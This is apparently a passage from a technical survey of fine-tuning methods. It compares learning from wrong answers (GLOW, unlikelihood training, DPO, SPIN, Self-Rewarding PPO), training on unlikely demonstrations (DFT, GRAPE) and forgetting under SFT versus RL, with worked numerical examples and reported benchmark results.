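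Filtering out the five wrong answers would have the same effect on this question. Tagging is useful only if the wrong answers contain something worth learning, such as the sound steps in a failed solution, and if the model's output depends on the tag. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so if the tag has little effect, training on "Sydney" after "incorrect" will make "Sydney" more likely after "correct" too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists two versions of the idea from 2024, one called mistake tuning and one that puts a prefix on each whole solution.

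The GLOW method (Gain-based Loss Weighting) does not use labels at all. Tian and colleagues developed it after finding that models trained on wrong solutions did better outside the training subject. GLOW trains on right and wrong solutions together and gives more weight to examples on which the model is making little progress. If $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss on example $i$ in pass $t$ through the data, the weight is

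$$w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\left(1-\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ell_i^{(t-1)}-\ell_i^{(t)}\right]\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, for instance, an example whose loss has fallen by 0.10 gets a weight of 0.54, and one whose loss has fallen by 0.01 gets 0.95. In the first pass all weights are 1.

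After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.4% on general reasoning with correct solutions only, 65.6% with the unweighted mixture and 67.3% with GLOW. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the solutions labeled wrong, many of which may have been correct. The weights helped more on mathematics itself, where GLOW scored 55.2%, against 52.7% for the unweighted mixture and 53.5% for correct solutions only. GLOW also kept its advantage over the unweighted mixture after both models received the same RL, scoring 76.5% on MMLU against 72.8%.

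GLOW cannot distinguish a difficult example from a useless one. The model may make no progress on a garbled solution, and GLOW will then give that solution a high weight. In the researchers' own analysis, GLOW tended to give wrong solutions more weight early in training. The model therefore imitates them more strongly, which helps only if their good parts outweigh their errors.

### Why reversing the loss is unstable

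A developer can try to lower the probability $p$ of a bad answer by reversing the sign of the SFT loss and minimizing $\log p$, but $\log p$ has no lowest value. It is −0.7 when $p$ is 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million, and training can always reduce it further. The push on the bad answer's logit is $-(1-p)$, which is near its strongest when the model has almost stopped giving that answer. The resulting weight changes can damage other answers.

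The reversed loss also raises every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns most of the probability to "Melbourne", and the developer penalizes only "Sydney". The table shows three training steps, with each logit changing by exactly the amount the loss pushes it. The last column uses a gentler loss, described below.

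| Answer | Before | Reversed SFT, 1 step | Reversed SFT, 3 steps | Unlikelihood, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Sydney (penalized) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

"Sydney" almost disappears, but the model now gives nearly all its probability to another wrong answer, and the right answer has lost more than two thirds of its probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the penalized answer is already unlikely. If "Melbourne" had a probability of 0.6, "Canberra" 0.399 and "Sydney" only 0.001, one step against "Sydney" would free almost no probability, yet "Melbourne" would rise to 0.65 and "Canberra" would fall to 0.35. *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in RL, extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses. Penalizing an unlikely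 response also lowers the probability of nearly every other response and shifts that probability to the most likely one.

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to reduce repetition in generated text, fixes the first problem by minimizing

$$-\log(1-p)$$

This loss falls to 0 as the bad answer's probability $p$ approaches 0. The push on the answer's logit is $-p$, so it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.01, the size of the push is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the reversed SFT loss. The developer needs only answers or tokens known to be bad, and doesn't need a better answer to pair with each one.

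But unlikelihood training does not solve the second problem, because the probability it takes from wrong answers still goes mainly to outputs that were already likely. Training on good answers at the same time can direct some of that probability to them. When answers are long, applying the loss to every token of a failed solution also makes its good steps less likely.

### Comparing two answers

DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also needs a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $y_w$ as the better answer and $y_l$ as the worse one, the loss is

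$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Each update combines an SFT step on the better answer with a reversed SFT step on the worse one. Both steps get smaller as the gap between the answers grows. The loss also cannot fall below 0, so DPO avoids the unlimited penalty of the reversed loss.

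*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two parts. Early in training, the SFT part moves the model towards its eventual behaviour and the reversed part holds it back. Later the roles switch, and the reversed part visibly influences the model's final behaviour on prompts unlike the training data. The paper suggests this may be one reason DPO generalizes better than SFT.

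However, the DPO loss can decrease even when the better answer becomes less likely. Suppose the better answer's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while the worse answer's falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The better answer was four times as likely as the worse one and is now twenty times as likely, so the loss decreases. But the combined probability of the two answers has fallen by 0.29, and that probability has moved to answers that are not in the preference data.

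### When "No" over "Never" produces "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers. This fall is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers. To find out where it goes, they trained three models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each run used a single prompt and two one-word answers, so neither long answers nor conflicts between prompts could explain the result.

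Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

Their explanation starts with how a model computes a logit. The model converts the prefix into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. When DPO trains a model on a pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never", it moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two words have in common, including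 their negative meaning.

A made-up example with two numbers per token shows the result. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −1). The direction is then (0, −1). Moving the embedding by 3 in this direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 3 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. Probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes" become 0.46, 0.003 and 0.54. The change makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" the most likely answer.

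The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference data to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

To identify the pairs responsible, they devised a similarity score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the other answer. The score is

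$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

where the first term multiplies matching numbers and adds them up, and the second does the same with $H^+$ and itself. Higher scores mean more similar answers. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals, and did so more effectively than adding an SFT term for the preferred answer.

Researchers disagree about how much displacement is avoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that some is inevitable. If the preferred answers are typical of what the reference model writes, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers is the negative of a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the model lowers the preferred answers' log probability on average. The premise is reasonable when the reference model has just had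 SFT on those answers. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without SFT, so this effect cannot be the only cause.

Their advice to use clearly different pairs may also conflict with other evidence. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* cites work in which near misses taught models much more than random wrong answers did, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A near miss shows the model where an answer goes wrong, but it may also resemble the right answer enough to cause displacement. The two findings can both hold if some near misses look similar to the right answer to a reader but not in the model's hidden embeddings. A developer can check this by computing the similarity score before training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes another remedy,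 changing the optimizer instead of the data.

### Learning only from wrong answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that training on wrong answers alone can work in RL, despite the problems with the reversed loss. In RL, the wrong answers come from the model itself.

Suppose each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and each right one gets 0. A wrong answer with probability $p$ makes up a fraction $p$ of the samples, and each of those samples pushes its logit by $-(1-p)$. Its own samples therefore contribute an average push of $-p(1-p)$, which shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes rare. RL also finds all the common mistakes, not just the one in a fixed dataset. In the example where the model favoured Melbourne, RL would sample and penalize both "Melbourne" and "Sydney". Counting samples of all three answers, the average pushes would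 be −0.05 for "Melbourne", −0.04 for "Sydney" and +0.09 for "Canberra", so the right answer would rise.

On average, these penalties change the model in the same way as rewarding right answers with +1 and ignoring wrong ones. The two methods differ when samples are few. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, there are no right answers to train on, but training on the wrong ones still moves the model away from what it tried. If one attempt succeeds, rewarding it also lowers the probability of other correct solutions that weren't sampled. Penalizing the failures tends to spread probability over the remaining answers, which may keep more variety.

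This still works only if the model already gives reasonable answers some probability. When every sampled answer is wrong, the reward doesn't indicate what would be right, and training shifts probability to the model's next most likely answers. If a rare wrong answer is sampled, it is also pushed down at nearly full strength, which brings back the squeezing effect.

### Treating the model's own answers as worse

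A developer with demonstrations but no preference data can still use a loss like DPO's by assuming that the demonstrator always writes a better answer than the model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version SPIN. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt in the SFT dataset. Training then produces the next model by minimizing

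$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y$ is the demonstration. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the better answer, the model's own answer as the worse one and the previous model as the reference.

In one example from the SPIN paper, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration states that the assistant has no current data but that buses have historically been most popular. The model's first answer contained precise but invented figures, including 55% for cars, and SPIN penalized that answer. After one round of training, the model's answer acknowledged a lack of recent statistics and gave no percentages. Ordinary SFT would have trained the model on the demonstration without using the answer that contained the invented figures.

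Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with SFT on a large set of conversations, using 50,000 prompts from that set. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, including gains of 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Further SFT on the same conversations added less than a point. After one round, the SPIN model scored about the same as a version trained by DPO on 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

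The assumption about the demonstrator was safe in this experiment. The paper calls the data human-annotated, but the conversations were generated by OpenAI models much stronger than the one being trained. In general, the assumption becomes less safe as the model improves. Suppose demonstrations are right 90% of the time and the demonstrator's mistakes are independent of the model's.

| Model's accuracy | Pairs with only the demonstration right | Pairs with only the model right |
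|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 6% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

SPIN treats the demonstration as better than the model's own answer in every pair. The informative pairs are those in which exactly one answer is correct. If the demonstrator is 90% accurate and the model is 60% accurate, the demonstration is the correct answer in most of these pairs. When the model also reaches 90%, the right and wrong preferences cancel out. At 95%, the model's answer is the correct one in most of them, so training would lower its accuracy towards the demonstrator's.

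The mathematics in the paper leads to the same ceiling. Under idealized conditions, the next model is proportional to

$$\pi_t\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the demonstrations came from. If demonstrations answer "Canberra" 90% of the time and the model does so 50% of the time, then with $\lambda = 2$ the model's rate rises to 75%, then 84%, then 87%, approaching 90% but never passing it. The process stops when the model matches the demonstrator, mistakes included. The SFT loss has the same ideal endpoint, so SPIN can only get closer to it in practice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling, and their gains shrank towards zero over the rounds.

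Another team had less success with SPIN. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, SPIN lowered the average score of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 29.96 to 28.29. The paper describes SPIN as an improvement over SFT, but only some of the individual scores improved. The paper also notes that SPIN can use only prompts that have demonstrations.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. The method looks for a reward that would make the demonstrations as likely as possible under a model trained to maximize that reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In practice, the method alternates between raising the reward of demonstrations relative to the model's own answers and training the model on that reward.

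This can be less extreme than SFT. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the only demonstration contains the third. SFT would eventually raise the third answer's probability to 1. If the reward can be at most twice the strength of the penalty, the inferred reward raises it only to 0.79 and leaves 0.11 for each of the other two.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to tell good answers from bad ones without seeing any labelled bad ones. They trained models only on the preferred answers from a preference dataset, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to preferred and rejected answers in the test set. The SFT model assigned higher probabilities to the rejected answers, while models trained with an inferred reward did the reverse.

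Training a separate reward model roughly doubles the resources needed, so a second version of the method builds the reward into the language model. This version includes SPIN as a special case. Its best average score for a 7-billion-parameter model was 61.03, up from 59.48, but SPIN did essentially as well in the same tests, scoring 61.02 after two rounds.

The formula for this version also shows how close it is to SFT. Each update raises the log probability of a demonstration and lowers that of an answer sampled from the model. If the sample comes from the current model, the lowering steps cancel out on average, because the gradient of a model's log probability has mean zero over its own samples. This leaves only the SFT update. Any lasting difference has to come from other details, such as using samples from an earlier version of the model or giving less weight to pairs that the model already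 separates well.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* gets its reward from two models that the developer already has:

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

An answer gets a high reward if SFT made it much more likely than it was under the base model. RL with PPO then trains the fine-tuned model on its own answers to new prompts, which pushes it further in the same direction as SFT. The new prompts need no demonstrations, so the method is useful when there are many prompts but few good answers.

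Mistral-7B averaged 21.81 before training, 29.96 after SFT and 32.43 after this RL stage. Extending SFT from two to six passes over the data lowered the average to 24.22, so longer training alone does not explain the gain. On an instruction-following test, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with 31.1% when PPO used a separate reward model trained on preferences.

Unlike SPIN, this method does not stop when the model matches the demonstrator, because the reward measures how much SFT raised an answer's probability rather than the answer's quality. If SFT raised the probability of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.6 and that of a wrong one from 0.01 to 0.05, their rewards are 0.69 and 1.61, and RL favours the wrong answer. The researchers therefore warn that the reward is less reliable when the demonstrations are poor, the SFT stage overfits or the base model is weak.

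### Which methods are still supervised fine-tuning

Masking, correction, critique training, tagging and GLOW are all SFT, though some leave out tokens or weight examples differently. Unlikelihood training and DPO directly lower the probability of particular answers, so they are different methods even when a developer combines them with SFT. SPIN uses an SFT dataset but a preference loss.

| Method | Still SFT? | What it needs besides demonstrations |
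|---|---|---|
| Masking | Yes | Labels, critiques and checked revisions |
| Correcting a failed step | Yes | The location of the mistake and a better action |
| Critique fine-tuning | Yes | A teacher's critiques |
| Tagging | Yes | A label for each answer |
| GLOW | Yes, with weights | Unfiltered answers, without labels |
| Unlikelihood training | No | Answers or tokens known to be bad |
| DPO | No | Comparisons between answers |
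| RL on wrong answers only | No | A checker for the model's own answers |
| SPIN and inferred rewards | No | The assumption that the demonstrator is better |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | Only its first stage | The base model and, optionally, more prompts |

The most informative additions usually take the most work to produce. A label marks a solution as wrong, while a critique can also identify where and why it failed, but someone has to write the critique. SPIN avoids this work by assuming that demonstrations are better than the model's own responses, so it cannot detect a wrong demonstration.

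## Demonstrations the model would be unlikely to write

A demonstration can be correct and still be something the model would be unlikely to write. It may use unusual words or state a fact that was missing from the model's earlier training data. Researchers have blamed such text for unstable training, failures to learn, and forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data.

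### Measuring the mismatch

The usual measure is the average negative log probability per token, using the probabilities that the model assigns before fine-tuning. For a response $y$ with $T$ tokens and a starting model $\pi_0$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the SFT loss per token at the start of training. *MIXSD* (2026), which proposes a method for teaching models new facts, averages the same quantity over a whole dataset.

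Suppose a prompt asks for 15% of 80. One person writes "The answer is 12" and another writes "One thus obtains twelve". Both answers are correct. The probabilities below for each answer are made up, and each word counts as one token.

| Usual wording | Probability | −log p | Unusual wording | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.69 | One | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| answer | 0.8 | 0.22 | thus | 0.01 | 4.61 |
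| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | obtains | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.11 | twelve | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 0.27 | | | 3.51 |

The push on each token's logit is 1 minus its probability, so the pushes add up to 0.85 for the usual wording and 3.39 for the unusual one. The unusual answer has about four times as much influence on training, and 82% of its push goes to "One thus obtains" rather than to the number. The same weights also determine the opening words of the model's other answers, so training on the unusual answer may change how the model responds outside arithmetic too.

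Chandra and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since the correct human solutions had a higher starting loss than the model-written ones and led to lower accuracy.

The average loss can also hide the most important token. Suppose a ten-token sentence in the model's usual style contains one unfamiliar name. If the name has a probability of 0.0001 and each of the other tokens has a loss of 0.1, the average is only 1.01. By this measure the sentence is much closer to the model's own writing than "One thus obtains twelve", even though only the sentence with the name contains something new.

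### The reward hidden in the SFT gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, describe the influence of unlikely text in RL terms. For a demonstration $y^*$, SFT moves the weights in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)$. This can be rewritten as an average over the model's own responses by summing over every possible response, keeping only the one that equals $y^*$, and then multiplying and dividing by its probability:

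$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The basic RL update has the same form, with the reward in place of the fraction. So SFT makes the same average update as RL with a reward of $1/\pi(y^*\mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for everything else. (The reward of +1 in the earlier comparison applies when the responses come from the dataset instead of the model.)

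In the arithmetic example, the reward is 2.9 for the usual wording and 1,250,000 for the unusual one. But the model would write the unusual answer only once in 1,250,000 attempts, so the average reward is 1 in both cases. SFT also never samples these responses, so it avoids the erratic updates that a huge but rare reward would cause in RL. Both points weaken Wu and colleagues' argument that such extreme rewards cause excessively large updates and make the model overfit unusual demonstrations. The derivation does show that SFT fully compensates for a response being unlikely, while RL with a fixed reward would almost ignore that response.

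Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the compensation by multiplying the loss by the probability. The probability of a whole response is usually tiny, so they apply the weight to each token separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{sg}\big[\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here sg, short for stop-gradient, means that the training software treats the weight as a constant. The push on a token with probability $p$ changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, the same as for the loss $-p$ discussed earlier. In the unusual arithmetic answer, "twelve" now gets 58% of the total push instead of 18%.

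Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions and averaged their accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

After DFT, the training tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let", which suggests that the method does ignore many differences of style. However, the derivation explains less of the gain than it seems to, because it concerns whole responses. When the researchers weighted each whole response by its probability, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.75, slightly worse than with no training, so the benefit came from choosing which tokens to learn within a response.

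### Style or substance

DFT weakens the push on an improbable token regardless of why the token is improbable. If a demonstration names the winner of an election held after the model's original training, the model may give the name a probability of 0.001. The push on the name is then about 0.001, just as it was for "One". The model therefore learns almost nothing from either the name or the odd phrasing, although the demonstration was included to teach the name.

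Wu and colleagues found this weakness themselves on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They conclude that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions, and recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe the dilemma in terms of the probabilities that training aims for at each position:

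$$Q_t=\gamma_t\,\delta_{y_t}+(1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde\pi_t$$

The term $\delta_{y_t}$ puts all the probability on the demonstration's token, $\tilde\pi_t$ spreads it over alternatives, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on the demonstration's token. SFT sets $\gamma_t$ to 1. DFT sets it to the probability the model currently gives that token, and uses the model's own predictions as the alternatives. When the token is very unlikely, DFT's target is therefore almost identical to what the model already predicts, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

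Xie and colleagues keep the same $\gamma_t$ but blend a teacher model's predictions into the alternatives. If the teacher also gives "One" a low probability as the opening word, the student doesn't have to learn it. If the teacher confidently predicts the election winner, the student learns the name. Their method consistently did better than the methods they compared it with across ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset. None of these tests covered new facts, which would require a teacher that can already predict them.

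### Choosing the likeliest correct answer

When a prompt has several correct responses, a developer can train on the one the model would be most likely to write. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) call this method GRAPE in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. They collected responses to about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic prompts from models with up to 405 billion parameters, and used the final answers to filter out invalid responses. For each prompt, they kept the remaining response with the highest probability under the base model, then ran ordinary SFT. The table shows averages over nine coding and mathematics scores.

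| Answers used for SFT | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| All from the strongest model, Llama 3.1 405B | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| Likeliest under the base model | 36.3 | 41.5 |

Training on the answers the model was most likely to write worked better than training on the strongest model's answers, and for Llama, tripling the number of randomly chosen answers made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested GRAPE on existing data, pooling answers from two open projects, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, for 350,400 prompts with at least two answers each. Training on the answers GRAPE selected beat training on the whole pool, which was 4.5 times as large, by up to 6.1%.

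Part of the gain could come from response length. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, so the ranking favours short answers unless it adjusts for length.

GRAPE partly avoids the dilemma because all the candidate answers are correct, so choosing among them changes the wording or the method but not the result. This limits its use for new facts, since every correct answer about the election must contain the same improbable name. A developer who always picks the most likely solution may also discard a better method that the model does not yet use. Zhang and colleagues advise against taking every answer from the base model, which could reinforce its biases and leave it with nothing new to learn.

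### Facts that are new to the model

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions it could not. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it could answer correctly before. Stopping training early limited these errors, because by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

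A model may be unlikely to write a demonstration because it lacks the information needed to answer. If a demonstration names the founder of a company that was absent from the model's earlier training data, the model could only have guessed the name. SFT raises the probability of that name, but it may also make the model more likely to give specific names in general, whether or not it has learned the correct ones.

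Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* that models fail to learn some demonstrations even when trained until the loss stops improving. After training, they turned each example into a multiple-choice question with the original response as the correct option, and had the model answer it five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model never chose the correct option. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples (±2.1 points) were unlearned.

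This figure could be too high or too low. SFT had trained the models to write the responses, not to choose between options, so some of the failures may come from the format of the test. But a model that guessed among four options would have a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, which was enough for the example to count as learned.

Xue and colleagues trace the failures to five causes: missing background knowledge, conflicts with what the model has already learned, contradictions between demonstrations, later training data overwriting earlier data, and too little practice with rare or complex patterns. The first two make the demonstration's text improbable. To supply missing knowledge, they collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar entity, mixed them with four times as much general text, continued pretraining the base model on the mixture, and then repeated SFT.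 Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points, whereas extra passes of SFT alone helped only slightly.

Training a model on documents that mention an entity in many contexts probably raises the probability it assigns to a later demonstration about that entity. But the documents also contained information that the demonstrations did not, so the test scores could have risen even if the model learned no more from the demonstrations.

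### Does unlikely text cause forgetting?

SFT on a new task can also damage unrelated abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the damage depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model, and the prompts $x$ come from the new task. A developer can compute it without any data from the older tasks.

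They first tested the idea on a small network that classified pictures of handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2, and the odd digits 0.2 in total. It could become fully correct by dividing the odd digits' share between "4" and "8" in proportion, which gives 0.75 and 0.25, or by always answering "8". The divergence of the new answers from the old ones, $\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second. RL tends towards the nearer solution because it reweights answers that the network already gives, while SFT trains the network to give whatever answers the labels specify.

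The researchers measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on pictures of clothing, which it had also learned to classify. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation across training methods and settings. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. The divergence in the opposite direction, the one in the worked example, explained 93%, so the digit test does not clearly favour either direction.

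SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers gave it correct labels chosen to minimize the divergence. This is good evidence that SFT's forgetting in the digit test comes from its labels, not its loss.

For language models, the curve explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. The RL runs used GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Even in the best SFT runs, scores on older tests fell more than in RL runs with similar scores on the new task.

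Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found larger losses. They ran SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with GRPO. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: average drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
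| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written itself. Forgetting was still severe, which suggests that unlikely text is not the only cause. One explanation is that SFT on a fixed set of answers keeps raising their probability towards 1, which lowers the probability of other answers. Forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, which is closer to training on text that the model samples as it learns. They also report that KL divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments.

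Chen and colleagues base their own explanation on the two directions of KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes them by where the samples come from. SFT learns from samples of the target distribution, while RL learns from samples of the model. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate humps of probability. When the model could form only one hump, learning the new task reduced the overlap with the old hump by 0.64 under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective. When the model had two humps, the SFT objective still reduced the overlap by 0.12, while the RL objective moved the spare hump and left the old one largely intact. The advantage of RL in this simulation therefore depends on the model being able to represent old and new behaviour separately.

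Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, replied that much of the reported forgetting came from the training settings. The two that matter most are the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used to compute each change. Developers usually choose both based only on performance on the new task. When Qwen 2.5 7B learned to use software tools, lowering both settings reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the older tests. They also repeated the worst case from *Retaining by Doing*, in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere.

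Most of their other comparisons were with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the student learns from its own sampled text. For each method, they chose the settings with the best sum of gain and retention.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
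| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

When trained for the bar exam, the model learned less and forgot more with SFT than with SDFT. If the developer would accept a drop of up to 3 points elsewhere, SFT could raise the exam score by only 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for SDFT. SDFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates.

The three studies differ in ways that affect what each can claim:

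| | Models | Compared with SFT | Choice of SFT settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | GRPO | Best trade-offs among dozens of runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, 1B to 8B | GRPO and a simpler RL method | Mostly one recipe, with a separate check of a lower learning rate |
| Joshi and colleagues | Mainly Qwen 2.5 7B | SDFT, and GRPO in the MMLU case | Best sum of gain and retention among 21 combinations |

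Chen and colleagues show that a common SFT recipe can cause severe forgetting. They also tried a learning rate ten times lower for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task, even after more passes over the data. The reply shows that SFT does not always involve this trade-off, since better training settings removed it in Chen and colleagues' most extreme case. But the reply compares SFT with RL in only one setting, so it does not show that SFT retains as much as RL across tasks.

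The reply is also compatible with the KL explanation, since a lower learning rate may work by keeping the model closer to where it started. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the size of the weight changes and in the training loss and found none, but they do not list KL divergence among the signs they tried. Their results are harder to reconcile with those of Shenfeld and colleagues on the chemistry questions, which both teams used. Both searched many settings, but only Joshi and colleagues found that SFT could learn the task with little forgetting. The difference in model size could explain this, as could differences in the demonstrations or the range of settings.

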